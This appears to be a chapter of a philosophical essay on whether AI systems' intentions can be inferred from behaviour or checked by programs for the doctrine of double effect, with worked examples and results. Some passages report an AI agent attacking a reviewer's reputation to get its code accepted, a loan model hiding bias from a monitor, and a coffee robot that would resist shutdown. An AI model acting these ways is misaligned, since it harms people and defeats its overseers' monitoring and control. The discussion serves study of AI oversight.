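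*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) studies how far an agent's unknown beliefs limit what an observer can predict about it, even under strong assumptions. The observer knows that the agent is competent and chooses the action it believes is best, and she can see how much utility it receives, but she can't see its causal model of the world.

Bellot and colleagues give the example of a medical system that chooses between two treatments. In its usual patients, the first treatment works 40 per cent of the time and the second 60 per cent. The system then has to treat patients whose blood pressure another drug holds at a fixed level. Bellot and colleagues write down two causal models that agree on everything in the existing records. In one, the first treatment will work for only 20 per cent of the new patients and the second for 80. In the other,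 the first will work for 80 per cent and the second for 40. An observer can't tell which model the system uses, so she can't predict which treatment it will choose.

Bellot and colleagues also ask whether an observer can tell if a system "intends" to be fair. They define this as the system's own causal model implying that changing someone's sex or race would make no difference to the expected result. This is closer to a belief than to an aim, but behaviour doesn't settle it either. Suppose a decision works out well for 70 per cent of one group. The system might believe that belonging to the other group would change that figure by anything from −70 to +30 percentage points. The observer can never conclude that the system intends to be unfair, because the range always includes zero, or that it is close to fair, because the range is always 100 points wide.

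A system's beliefs about harm are easier to narrow down from its behaviour. With the treatments above, choosing the second treatment harms a patient if the first would have cured them and the second won't. The share of its usual patients that the system believes it harms in this way has to be between 0 and 40 per cent. An inspector can therefore use behaviour to get some idea of how much harm a system foresees.

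These results assume that the observer knows the system's utility. Bellot and colleagues find that if the system has instead learned to pursue a substitute, and she knows nothing about how that substitute relates to the utility in her records, she can't infer anything about what it will do in new circumstances. If she can assume that the two are closely correlated, her predictions are only slightly less precise than they would be if she knew the system's utility. An inspector applying double effect usually can't assume this, because she is trying to find out what the system is really pursuing.

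### Motives hidden from their owner

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord argue that an inspector who asks a system what it intends is relying on its honesty. Even an honest agent can be wrong about itself. Kant wrote in *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysics of Morals* (also translated as the *Groundwork*) that experience can never establish with complete certainty a single case in which someone acted purely from duty. He thought self-examination cannot rule out a hidden selfish impulse, even behind a great sacrifice, and added that we like to flatter ourselves by claiming nobler motives than we had.

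Kant's remark supports the premise only in its strict sense. It is also about motives, which are different from intentions. A merchant may be unsure why he charges everyone the same price, but he can hardly doubt that he intends to charge it. Still, Kant's point makes any agent's sincere report of why it acted weaker evidence, including a machine's.

### How people manage it every day

A natural objection is that people constantly judge each other's intentions and usually agree. If someone sees a driver hit a dog to avoid a child, she doesn't wonder whether he was trying to hit the child and failed. A theory that implies she can't rule that out seems mistaken.

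Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people make these judgements and often agree. Since their theorem also applies to human observers, they infer that people must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone. For example, we know roughly what other people want and fear, because we want and fear similar things, and we know how they behave when they are tired or frightened. We also know that few drivers want to kill dogs. But the agreement has limits. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways.

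This reply shows that the theorem doesn't make all judgements of intention guesswork. Behaviour can support a confident judgement when we have the right background knowledge, but the reply doesn't establish that we have that knowledge about machines.

Some of how we infer people's intentions from their behaviour carries over to artificial agents. *Math for AI safety* (2026) observes that when an AI agent books the wrong flight, even its operator asks what it was trying to do, and that treating such agents as having goals is increasingly useful for predicting them. It also calls for definitions of "goal" and "belief" precise enough to let us measure them. An agent that searches for flights, compares prices and enters a passenger's name is very probably trying to book a flight. Here we can safely assume that the agent chooses sensible means to its end, because the task is familiar and the agent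 is competent.

Knowing which aims are common among people is less useful for interpreting artificial agents. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) notes that security analysts usually infer an attacker's goals from factors such as ideology, money or past operations. It describes an AI agent instructed to get its code accepted. When a reviewer rejected the code, the agent tried to damage the reviewer's reputation. In a person, this would probably look like resentment, but the paper interprets it as a means of getting the code accepted. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) similarly warns researchers not to rely only on human-like explanations of an agent's behaviour.

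Explanations of behaviour that would be absurd for a person can be realistic for a machine. Nobody supposes that a person systematically pursues the opposite of what she wants, but a programmer who gets one plus or minus sign wrong can build a machine that does. Complicated behaviour can also be a reflex. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) gives the example of a dog that whines at the door when it doesn't need to go out. The dog may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may only have learned that whining gets it into the garden.

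Smith and colleagues discuss a language model that other researchers trained to summarise loan applications. The training rewarded the model for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised it for mentioning nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from the disfavoured groups more critically, which the monitor missed. If a human loan officer wrote such summaries, most people would conclude that he was hiding his prejudice on purpose. The model might be planning to conceal its bias, or it might have acquired a habit of describing some nationalities more harshly, with no further aim. Smith and colleagues think the habit is more likely because the training task was so narrow, but they say more investigation is needed to find out.

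## Writing double effect into a program

An engineer who builds an agent from scratch can give it explicit goals, so she doesn't have to infer its aims from its behaviour. She can then write the moral rule in the same language as the goals. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord did this for double effect, using a formal logic with symbols for belief, obligation and intention. A theorem prover, a program that searches for proofs, then checks whether a given act complies with the rule.

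### The clauses in words and symbols

The prover starts from Γ, a set of statements describing the world, the agent and the agent's duties. "Γ ⊢ p" means that p follows from Γ, and "Γ ⊬ p" means that it doesn't. An effect is a fact that can hold at one time and not at another, such as a person's being dead. The utility function μ scores each effect, good or bad, at each moment. Suppose agent *a* does act α at time *t* in situation σ. Up to a time horizon H, the act complies with double effect if it meets five conditions, slightly simplified here:

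1. No rule forbids the act: Γ ⊬ O(a, t, σ, ¬happens(action(a, α), t)). O stands for an obligation, and a forbidden act is one that the agent has an obligation not to do.
2. The net utility exceeds a threshold γ. For every moment y from t + 1 to H, the program adds μ(f, y) for each effect f that the act starts and subtracts it for each effect that the act ends. The total must be greater than γ.
3. The agent intends at least one good effect g: Γ ⊢ I(a, t, Holds(g, y)).
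4. The agent intends no bad effect. For every bad effect b, Γ ⊬ I(a, t, Holds(b, y)).
5. No bad effect is a means to a good one. For every bad b and good g, Γ ⊢ ¬▷(Holds(b, t₁), Holds(g, t₂)), where ▷ stands for "is a means to".

The published formula for the first condition has an extra negation sign in front of O, which looks like a slip. Taken literally, the formula would reject an act whenever the prover could show that the agent was free to do it. The third condition also requires that the act still exceed the threshold when the program ignores any good effects the agent doesn't intend. For example, a surgeon can't justify a dangerous operation by a benefit he doesn't intend.

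A missing proof has opposite effects on the last two conditions. An act fails the condition on means unless the prover can show that the harm is not a means, but it passes the condition on bad intentions unless the prover can show that the agent intends the harm. An agent therefore passes the second of these by default if nobody has written anything about its bad intentions into Γ. The system also builds on first-order logic, in which no procedure can establish in every case that a proof doesn't exist. With larger models, a checker that stops at a time limit might clear an agent whose bad intention it would have proved with more time.

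Govindarajulu and Bringsjord also state a condition that they leave out of the formal version because it is hard to compute. If the act has bad effects, the agent must wish that the situation were different and that it didn't have to act. Their follow-up paper, *Counterfactual Conditionals in Quantified Modal Logic* (2017), splits this into the agent's desire to be in a different situation and its belief that it would then act differently. The prover derived the desire in about 0.8 seconds and the belief in about 8.4 seconds. But one of its premises was that agents who are not in a dilemma do something with only good effects. The program therefore deduces the agent's reluctance by assuming that the agent is well behaved, and whether it is well behaved is part of what an inspector would want to find out.

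### Two simulated trolleys

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord tested the formal version on two trolley problems, in which a runaway trolley will kill two people on the track ahead. In one scenario, the agent can switch the trolley to a side track, where it will kill a third person. In the other, the agent can stop the trolley only by pushing the third person in front of it, which will kill him. Each death scores −1, everything else scores 0, and the threshold is 0.5. Either act leaves one person dead instead of two, a gain of 1, which exceeds the threshold.

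To decide whether one effect is a means to another, the program deletes every statement that mentions the people and things involved in the first effect. It then checks whether the second effect still follows. If the program deletes the third person from the switching scenario, the trolley still changes tracks and the two people survive, so his death is a side effect. If it deletes him from the pushing scenario, nothing stops the trolley, so his death counts as a means.

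| | Switching | Pushing |
|---|---|---|
| Statements in the model | 39 | 38 |
| Time to simulate doing nothing | 0.591 s | 0.602 s |
| Time to simulate the act | 1.116 s | 0.801 s |
| Time to check the condition on means | 0.49 s | 0.055 s |
| Verdict | Complies | Fails on means alone |

The prover took another 0.57 seconds in total to check the conditions on prohibition and intention for both scenarios. The simulations show that a computer can apply the rule quickly to a small, fully described case.

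We learn much less about intention from these verdicts, because it made no difference to them. The agent aimed to save the two people in both scenarios, and the prover found no intention to kill in either. Pushing failed the condition on means because of what causes what. The program therefore applies Markoč's objective reading of that condition, which can't separate the two pilots, since they fly the same raid. Only the condition on bad intentions could separate them, and only if Γ already implied that one of them intends the deaths.

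### Where the program gets the intention

In the simulations, the intention comes from a duty. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord wrote into Γ that the agent ought to save the two people. Under a rule of their logic, if an agent has a duty in its situation and believes that it does, it intends to do what the duty requires. They would have preferred the agent to work out the duty from more basic premises, but they point out that experimenters also tell their human subjects to save the people on the track. The rule may suit a well-built machine, but it rules out an agent that knows its duty and doesn't intend to do it, and a moral checker ought to detect such an agent.

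They also sketch how to apply the conditions to a planner, a program that searches for a sequence of actions to reach a given goal. Each action has preconditions and makes some facts true and others false. Here the intention is the goal that somebody typed in, so the checker doesn't have to infer it.

For planners they suggest a different test, in which one effect is a means to another if some action in the plan has the first effect as a precondition and a later action produces the second. This is only a preliminary sketch, and it gives strange results. Suppose a household robot spills water, mops it up and makes its owner a coffee. Mopping requires a spill and comes before the coffee, so the spill counts as a means to the coffee. If the robot left the puddle on the floor, its plan would pass. Read strictly, the test also misses a terror bomber who kills civilians and then demands surrender,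 because the demand both requires the deaths and produces the surrender, with no later action involved.

A second sketch deals with agents that only maximise a reward. Such an agent's only goal is to get as much reward as possible, and its description of the world may not separate good effects from bad ones. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord suggest breaking the description into separate variables and giving the agent goal states to reach while it collects reward. An engineer who did this would change the agent by giving it an intention that could be inspected.

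A checker must at least be able to establish, at any moment, what the system intends and what its rules prohibit. They call this the "gray box" requirement. A white box meets it because an inspector can read everything the system believes and intends. A black box, which only takes in information and puts out actions, fails it, as their example of the two cars and the dog was meant to show.

The requirement is to state what the system intends, but it doesn't specify how to tell whether that intention is the one guiding the system's actions.

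### Agents whose intentions are data

Dennis, Fisher and colleagues partly close that gap in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013). They study belief-desire-intention agents, whose architecture owes much to Bratman's account of planning. Such an agent stores its beliefs, its long-term goals and the goals it is currently pursuing as separate data, and consults them to choose its actions. Dennis and colleagues count the agent as intending something when it has it as a goal and has selected a plan that can achieve it.

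A model checker can then look the intention up. This is a program that explores every possible run of another program and tests whether a given statement is true in all of them. For a rescue robot, the statement might be

B found_human ⇒ ◇(B is_free ∨ I make_free)

where B means "believes", I means "intends" and ◇ means "at some later time". In words, if the robot believes it has found a trapped person, then eventually it either believes the person is free or intends to free them. The checker runs the robot's actual decision-making code and tries every combination of reports that the sensors might send. This is much better evidence than a label that the program never uses, because the same data that the checker reads also drives the robot's choices.

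The guarantee covers the robot's decisions but not their effects. Dennis and colleagues replace "nothing bad ever happens" with "the agent never believes that something bad happens", so a robot that drives over a buried person it mistakes for rubble could still pass the check. This is a serious limitation for most safety purposes. It matters less for double effect, which judges an agent by what it intends and foresees, because the robot neither intends nor foresees the injury.

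The method works only if engineers put the decisions in a separate component of this kind. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) describes ETHAN, an agent that receives its plans from another system, which labels each plan with the ethical principles it affects. Model checking showed that ETHAN chooses a plan that violates a principle only when every other option is worse. That result doesn't cover ETHAN's intentions, and it depends on the labels being right.

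### Double effect with the intention left out

Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier (2018), in *Embedded ethics*, wrote a version of double effect that has no symbol for intention. It requires that a decision be good or neutral in itself, that no bad fact be a means to a good one, and that the bad facts be in proportion to the good ones. They note that the rule on means can also concern what the agent wants, but assume that their agent never wishes for anything bad. *Macro Ethics Principles for Responsible AI Systems* (2022) describes three very similar rules by Berreby and colleagues.

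Because such a program doesn't need to look up an intention, it can run on any agent once someone has described the agent's options and their effects. But it can't distinguish the two pilots, and its verdicts are sometimes odd. Bonnemains and colleagues consider a man who must decide whether to push a stranger in front of a trolley to save five people. They find that pushing breaks the first two rules. Doing nothing breaks the third, because five deaths are out of proportion to the one life saved, so the program rejects both of his options.

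Bonnemains and colleagues also invented a dilemma for a military drone. It can fly into the path of a missile that is about to harm civilians, or carry on and destroy a launcher that threatens an important factory. Double effect rejects the first option, because the drone's destruction is a means of saving the civilians. They are unhappy with this, and ask whether we shouldn't expect a machine to sacrifice itself for a human life.

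Whether the decision to carry on passes depends on how the program compares groups of facts. In this example, harm to the civilians is assumed to be in proportion to saving the factory but not to saving the drone. The decision passes if the criterion is that every bad fact must be in proportion to at least one good fact. It fails if every good fact must be important enough to balance at least one bad fact, because the drone's survival isn't. If the programmer had listed the factory's safety as the only good fact, the decision would have passed on either criterion. Under the second criterion, an extra benefit can therefore make a permissible act impermissible.

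### The closeness problem

The drone's self-sacrifice resembles a standard example of double effect, in which a soldier throws himself on a grenade to protect his comrades. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents the case, the soldier intends to shield them and only foresees his own death. Bonnemains and colleagues, by contrast, count the drone's destruction as the means of protecting the civilians, but the drone protects them by being in the missile's way. If it survived the hit, they would be just as safe.

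The closeness problem is that we can describe an agent's means so narrowly that the harm closely connected to it no longer seems to be part of it. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett applied this point to the terror bomber, who strictly needs only for the enemy to believe that the civilians are dead until the war is over. If they then stood up unharmed, his plan would have worked just as well. He therefore seems to intend that they look dead and merely foresee that they will die.

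Philippa Foot described a party of cavers trapped by rising water because a large man is stuck in the exit. They have a stick of dynamite. They need him out of the exit but don't need him dead, and would be delighted if he survived the explosion. Hardly anyone accepts that this makes his death a side effect, but it is hard to say what is wrong with the argument.

A readable goal doesn't solve this problem. An inspector could open the terror bomber's complete and accurate list of goals and find "make the enemy believe that the civilians are dead", with no entry for killing anyone. The bomber would satisfy the condition on bad intentions, so the verdict would depend on the test of means.

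Programs have tested for means in at least two ways. The test in Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, which comes from an earlier system called HERA, changes a single fact from true to false. It leaves the causes of that fact alone, recalculates everything that depends on it, and counts it as a cause of a good effect if the good effect disappears. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord instead delete the person. If a model lists each victim's death separately from whatever is useful to the agent, the two tests give these results:

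| Case | Change "dead" to "alive" | Delete the victim |
|---|---|---|
| Switching the trolley | The two are still safe, so a side effect | The two are still safe, so a side effect |
| Pushing the man | His body still stops the trolley, so a side effect | Nothing stops the trolley, so a means |
| Bennett's bomber | The civilians still look dead, so a side effect | Nobody looks dead, so a means |
| Foot's cavers | The exit is still clear, so a side effect | The exit was never blocked, so a side effect |

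Changing one fact at a time excuses everybody. Deleting the victim works better in the trolley and bomber cases because it removes the victim's body and appearance along with the death. But it excuses the cavers, and would excuse anyone who kills a person for being in the way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of killing somebody because you know he is plotting to kill you, which double effect is supposed to forbid. If we delete the plotter, you are safe, so this test would count his death as a side effect.

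The deletion test also rules out acceptable acts. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord admit that their definition is "far from perfect" and stops being intuitive when two effects share an object. Their example is hitting a window with a bat. If we delete the bat and the window, the window doesn't break, but only because it no longer exists. The test therefore counts the hit as a means to the breakage, which happens to be correct. The test gives the wrong answer when an act helps and harms the same person. Suppose an operation cures a patient but leaves a scar. If we delete the patient, nobody recovers, so the test counts the scar as a means to her recovery, and the program would forbid the operation.

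### Two repairs

One repair treats a harm as intended when it is inseparable from what the agent intends. If "inseparable" means that the harm follows logically, the repair covers almost no harms, because surviving an explosion is logically possible. If it means that the harm is certain in the circumstances, the tactical bomber's killings also count as intended and are forbidden, because he can't destroy the factory without killing the people next door. Removing a pregnant woman's cancerous womb would be forbidden for the same reason, although defenders of double effect usually say that the doctor only foresees the death of the fetus.

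A more promising version counts the harm as intended if it is what the intended event consists of. Being blown to pieces is the caver's death, while the deaths in the houses are separate events from the destruction of the factory. This explains our judgement about both cases, but it fails if the man on the trolley track is injured in the collision and dies in hospital the next day. His death is then a separate event, so this version would not count it as intended. It would be strange if pushing him became easier to justify because he took longer to die.

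The philosopher Warren Quinn dropped the requirement that the agent intend the harm. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he asks instead whether the agent deliberately involves the victims in something to further his purpose, and whether they are harmed through being involved. Bennett's bomber uses the civilians to frighten the enemy, and the cavers use dynamite on the man, so both cases meet this test whether or not the agent needs the victims dead. The tactical bomber's case doesn't meet it, because he has no use for the people in the houses. Quinn's distinction therefore gives the expected verdict on each case, and it seems to me the better repair.

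The repair has two problems. Quinn allows direct involvement but requires a larger benefit to justify it, so a programmer would have to decide how much larger. His distinction also covers acts that double effect is supposed to permit. The soldier on the grenade deliberately involves himself in the explosion, and that involvement protects his comrades. The philosopher Shelly Kagan points out that if somebody else shoved the soldier onto the grenade, we would certainly say that this person intended the harm as a means. If the soldier's own act is still permissible, the reason can't be that his death is only a side effect.

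Quinn's version still depends on intention, because applying it requires knowing what the agent is deliberately using people for. When the terror bomber and the tactical bomber fly the same raid, only the terror bomber is using the civilians. An agent can less easily evade this version by redescribing the harm, but an inspector needs just as much access to the agent's plan as before.

### How the choice of variables decides the verdict

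Dennis and Fisher report a mistake from their own work that shows how much depends on the way a programmer describes a situation. They were developing a smart home that followed double effect, and wanted it to evacuate people during a fire at night. The model had these causal rules:

- The lights are on if the system turns them on.
- People can see if the lights are on or it is daylight.
- People leave if the system attempts an evacuation and they can see.
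- People are safe if they leave or there is no danger.

People's safety scored 10, and having the lights on scored −1 because they use electricity. The evacuation had a net score of 9, but the system refused to carry it out. If we change "the lights are on" to false, nobody can see, nobody leaves and nobody is safe. Having the lights on was therefore a bad effect that served as a means to a good one, and double effect forbids that however large the benefit.

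Dennis and Fisher argue that many people would have approved this model without noticing the problem. The developers couldn't agree on a solution at first. They now lean towards treating electricity use as a separate result of the lights being on, and assigning the −1 to that result. If we then change "the house uses electricity" to false and leave the lights on, everyone still gets out, so the condition on means no longer blocks the evacuation.

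The simplified model printed in the paper has two further problems with intention. It includes a table of what each action intends, in which somebody entered "the lights are on" as the intended result of turning them on. As long as that result scores −1, the system intends something bad. The table also gives "people leave the house" as the intended result of the evacuation, but the only result with a positive score is that people are safe. If unlisted scores are zero, the system intends nothing good and fails again. A programmer could correct this by adding one entry to the table. If she then overrode the moral check, the house would behave exactly as before, although the table would now list a good intention.

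The same change of variables that rescues the smart home also excuses the terror bomber. Suppose a programmer models his raid like this, with −10 for the deaths and 20 for ending the war:

- The civilians are dead if the bomb falls.
- The enemy surrenders if the civilians are dead.

Changing "dead" to "alive" prevents the surrender, so the deaths are a means and the program forbids the raid. Now suppose she adds a variable:

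- The civilians are dead if the bomb falls.
- The enemy believes that the civilians are dead if the bomb falls.
- The enemy surrenders if it believes that they are dead.

Changing "dead" to "alive" now leaves the enemy's belief unchanged, so the enemy still surrenders. The program therefore treats the deaths as a side effect and no longer flags them as a means, although the plane, the bomb and the pilot's plan are the same. Anscombe complained that an agent could excuse any deed by making a little speech to himself, and here an extra line in the model excuses the bombing in the same way.

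Requiring the most accurate model wouldn't help. The second model of the raid is more accurate than the first, since the enemy surrenders because of what it believes. A more detailed model is also more likely to separate the harm from the exact feature that the agent needs. Bonnemains and colleagues include only the facts that the agent's decision changes, but that rule would include both the civilians' deaths and the enemy's belief.

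A regulator could instead fix the variables in advance. It could, for example, require every model to assign the penalty for a death to the event that kills, so that "the bomb hits the civilians" would score −10. The enemy's belief depends on that event, so the program would again forbid the terror bomber's raid. It would still permit the tactical bomber's, because the factory would be destroyed even if the blast missed the houses. It would also forbid the cavers to use their dynamite on the man. An inspector could check whether a programmer had followed the convention, and a programmer couldn't avoid an awkward verdict by adding a variable. But the convention would have to treat the smart home differently, because assigning the cost of electricity to the lights stopped the evacuation. Whoever wrote the convention would have to decide which harms may be separated from their causes, and would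 be relying on moral judgements that the program was supposed to supply.

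## Testing intention by changing the circumstances

In the reservoir example, the inspector exposed the second controller by building a bank round the farmer's field, so opening the gate could no longer flood it. She could have learned the same thing by flooding the field herself. With the field already under water, the second controller scores 3 for keeping the gate shut and 2 for opening it, so it would keep the gate shut and let the town flood. The first controller would still open the gate, because it scores 7 for opening it and −2 for keeping it shut.

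Flooding the field is an example of the main behavioural proxy for intention. On this proposal, an agent intended an outcome if it would have acted differently had that outcome been certain to happen anyway. Someone who acts to bring about an outcome loses that reason for acting if the outcome will happen regardless. Making a foreseen side effect certain doesn't change his reasons, so he acts as before.

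### A fire and an insurance payment

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who burns down his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car.

To put numbers on it, suppose that the payout is worth 10 to Bob, that the fire costs him 2, and that he doesn't care about the car. Burning the garage gets him 10 − 2 = 8, and leaving it alone gets him nothing. We can then make each outcome certain in turn:

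- If the insurer were going to pay him anyway, leaving the garage alone would get him 10. That is at least as good as 8, so he intended to get the payout.
- If the car were going to burn anyway, leaving the garage alone would still get him nothing, and he would still start the fire. He therefore did not intend to destroy the car.

The test also handles actions that go wrong. Suppose a robotic surgeon operates on a patient who has a small chance of surviving with the operation and none without it, and the patient dies. The robot did not intend the death, because not operating would have been worse than taking the small chance. If the patient had lived, the robot would have intended the patient's survival, because it would have had no reason to operate on someone who was certain to survive anyway.

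Double effect forbids harm as a means as well as an end, so a useful test has to detect both. In another example from Ward and colleagues, a robot sent to fetch coffee intends to get the beans and run the espresso machine, because it would skip either step if the result were already there. For the same reason, it intends to resist being switched off before it has finished.

### When no single outcome is reason enough

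Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, had already developed a version of this test. They started from the rough idea that an agent intends an outcome if it would not have acted had its action made no difference to that outcome. To work out what the agent would have done, they assumed it maximises its expected utility.

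The example of Louis shows why the rough idea fails. Louis plants a bomb at the table where Rufus and Sibella will have lunch. He gets 50 units of utility from each death, and we can ignore his risk of going to jail. If either of them were certain to die anyway, Louis would still plant the bomb to kill the other. The rough idea therefore implies that he intended neither death.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner solve this by making several outcomes certain at once. If the agent did *a* and could have done *a′* instead, a set of outcomes passes their test when

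U(a) ≤ U(a′, with every outcome in the set fixed as *a* would have left it).

U is the agent's expected utility. With both deaths fixed, Louis gets 100 from doing nothing, as much as he gets from the bomb, so the set containing both deaths passes.

The set must also be minimal, meaning no smaller set inside it passes. Without this condition, anyone could add irrelevant outcomes to a set that already passed. Suppose Louis gets 100 units from Rufus's death and nothing from Sibella's. The set containing both deaths would still pass, but so would Rufus's death alone. Sibella's death is not part of a minimal set, so Louis did not intend it.

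The minimality condition sometimes excludes outcomes that the agent intended. Suppose a student studies to get good grades, which will also get her a job. She values the grades and the job at 10 each, and studying lowers her utility by 1, so she gets 19. If the grades were guaranteed, the job would follow, and she would get 20 without studying. The grades therefore pass the test on their own. If only the job were guaranteed, she would get 10 without studying, which is less than 19, so the job fails on its own. Adding the job to the grades makes the set larger than necessary, so the definition implies that she did not intend to get the job. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner get the right answer by adding a variable for her sense of accomplishment, which separates the grades from what she values about them. Ward and colleagues use the same minimality condition, so their definition needs the same repair.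 Without it, the definition could miss a harmful end if the agent also valued the step that led to it.

The result also depends on which alternatives we compare the action with. Suppose a man can save Tom and Jim, save George, or do nothing, and saving Tom and Jim will ruin his new shoes. He values each life at 10, and he subtracts 10.5 if the shoes are ruined and 1 for the trouble of saving anybody. Saving George is worth 9 to him and saving Tom and Jim is worth 8.5, so he saves George. If we compare this only with doing nothing, he did not intend to protect his shoes, because doing nothing would also have kept them clean. If we compare it with saving Tom and Jim, he did intend to protect them, because saving both men would be worth 19 to him if the shoes were certain to stay clean. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that the comparison may need to include what society regards as the moral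 choice. An inspector would then have to make a moral judgement before she could find out what the agent intended.

Ward and colleagues found two faults in the last step of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's earlier definition. Once we know what an agent was trying to affect, that step identifies which result it intended. The definition treats this as the best result that the agent thought possible. By this definition, someone who buys a lottery ticket intends to win the top prize, although Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner admit that "hopes" would be a more natural word.

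The faults appear in the example of an app that recommends videos to keep a user watching. Suppose he watches for an hour when the app shows him something addictive. On some nights he falls asleep with the app running, and it records five hours. Five hours is the best possible result, so the earlier definition implies that the app intends it, even though the app can't influence whether he falls asleep. The definition also implies that the app doesn't intend the one hour, which is its reason for choosing addictive videos.

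Ward and colleagues correct this by applying minimality to circumstances as well as outcomes. They make the outcome certain only in the circumstances where that affects the comparison. On nights when the user falls asleep, he "watches" for five hours no matter what the app shows him, so they exclude those nights.

### What the agent believes and what an inspector can see

The calculations so far use the agent's own causal model, because what someone intends depends on what he believes. Both papers discuss a standard example in which Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him, so agitated that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but he did not intend to kill him by running over that pedestrian, because he did not know who it was. Ward and colleagues use the term "subjective" for the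 version of their definition that uses the agent's own model. They prove that an agent that intentionally causes an outcome in this sense must believe that its decision causes it.

An inspector usually knows neither the agent's causal model nor its utility function, so Ward and colleagues add a behavioural definition of intention. The inspector changes the real environment so that a set of outcomes will happen whatever the agent does, then checks whether the agent changes its policy. If it does, and fixing only some of those outcomes wouldn't have changed the policy, the agent intended them.

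The two definitions agree under two assumptions. The first is that the agent is robustly optimal, meaning it chooses a policy with the highest expected utility however the inspector changes the environment. If Bob burned garages out of habit, he would burn this one even after the insurer had paid, and the inspector would conclude that he had not intended to get the money.

The second assumption is that the agent departs from the alternative only when it gains by doing so. Suppose the fire cost Bob nothing. If the payout were certain, he would get 10 whether or not he burned the garage. If he burned it anyway because he was indifferent, the subjective definition would still count the payout as intended, but the inspector would see no change in his behaviour.

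The first assumption is a strong version of the rationality assumption that, according to Armstrong and Mindermann, an observer must start with. Their theorem still applies to this test, because changing the circumstances would not expose a minimiser, and the inspector would conclude that its aims were the exact opposite of what they are.

The behavioural definition also applies to almost anything that adapts, as Ward and colleagues accept. For example, a thermostat switches off the heating if sunlight keeps the room at 20 degrees, so by this definition it had run the heating with the intention of warming the room. They say the definition is more appropriate the better we can model the system as a rational agent, which resembles Dennett's view of belief and desire.

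### A video game and a language model

Ward and colleagues first applied the behavioural test to agents that play CoinRun, a video game in which the player avoids obstacles to reach a coin. During the original training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. Research groups led by Langosco and by Shah had found that agents trained this way learned to run to the end of the level and ignored the coin if it was elsewhere.

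In one experiment, the researchers put the coin directly in front of such an agent, so that the agent was bound to collect it. The agent still ran to the end of the level, so it had not been running there to get the coin. Another agent had trained on levels with coins in many places. With the coin directly in front of it, this agent no longer travelled to the end, so by this test it did intend to get the coin. Both agents would have seemed equally intent on reaching the coin before the researchers moved it.

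The first result shows only that getting the coin was not a sufficient reason on its own. The full definition requires the inspector to check combinations of outcomes, which Ward and colleagues say isn't feasible. Even ten outcomes form 1,023 combinations.

The researchers also tried the test on GPT-4, a 2023 language model since replaced by newer ones. They added a sentence to the prompt that made an outcome certain, and counted a reply with a different meaning as a change of policy. In one exchange, a user who thought he was having a heart attack asked if he should chew some aspirin. GPT-4 told him to call for emergency help and not to treat himself. When the user added that an ambulance was already on its way, GPT-4 advised him to take the aspirin unless he was allergic. By this test, GPT-4 had intended its first reply to get him to seek help.

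In another exchange, Ward and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to get a user to say "banana". It hinted at a long yellow fruit, stopped when the user mentioned a banana, and continued when he mentioned an apple instead. They then told it that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". GPT-4 first tried to get him to say "monkey", then moved on to "banana" once he had. The test therefore detected GPT-4's means, getting the user to say "monkey", as well as its end.

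The banana game is a useful check on the method because the researchers chose the goal and so knew the right answer. An inspector's task is much harder because she doesn't know the goal. Ward and colleagues also present individual exchanges rather than how often each reply occurs over many attempts, and they note that a model's answers can depend on small details of the prompt.

### The intention-quotient

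Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, propose a different measure. They compare an agent with the best and worst possible agents for bringing about a particular event. Let P be the probability that the event happens if the agent follows its actual policy. P_max and P_min are the highest and lowest probabilities that any reasonable policy could achieve. The intention-quotient is

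ρ = (P − P_min) / (P_max − P_min).

The bottom of the fraction is the scope of agency, which measures how much the agent's choices could affect the event.

Suppose a car might hit a pedestrian. A policy designed to hit her would do so with probability 0.8, the most careful policy with probability 0.1, and the car's actual policy with probability 0.7. The scope of agency is 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7, and the quotient is (0.7 − 0.1) / 0.7, or about 0.86. The car is therefore nearly as dangerous as it could be, and it had plenty of choice. On sheet ice, the policy designed to hit her might do so with probability 0.80 and the most careful policy with probability 0.75. A high quotient would then mean very little, because no driver could have changed the risk much.

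Cano Córdoba and colleagues tested their method on a simulated collision in which a car on a slippery road hit a pedestrian who had stepped onto a crossing behind a parked truck. The truck blocked the car's view of her. The simulation had about 120,000 possible states. A program calculated the lowest and highest probabilities of a collision at each moment before impact, leaving out policies that stop the car when nobody is nearby. It then averaged the quotients, giving more weight to moments when the car had more choice.

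The researchers decided in advance that a quotient of at least 0.75 would count as evidence of intention, and one of at most 0.25 as evidence against it, if the average scope of agency was at least 0.5. In the original collision, the quotient was 0.73 and the scope of agency was only 0.18, so they could draw no conclusion. They then generated similar scenarios by varying how slippery the road was, how cautious the pedestrian was and whether the truck was there. With 21 scenarios, the average quotient rose to 0.84 and the scope of agency to 0.50, which they counted as evidence that the car had intended to hit the pedestrian.

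They also compared that car with two others:

| | First car | Second car | Third car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios examined | 21 | 100 | 26 |
| Intention-quotient | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.14 |
| Scope of agency | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| Conclusion | Evidence of intention | Not enough evidence | Evidence against intention |

(The first car's quotient matches the one in my example by coincidence.) We couldn't tell the three cars apart with any confidence in the original collision, but a single altered scenario could separate them clearly. Varying the circumstances is therefore useful even when it doesn't make an outcome certain.

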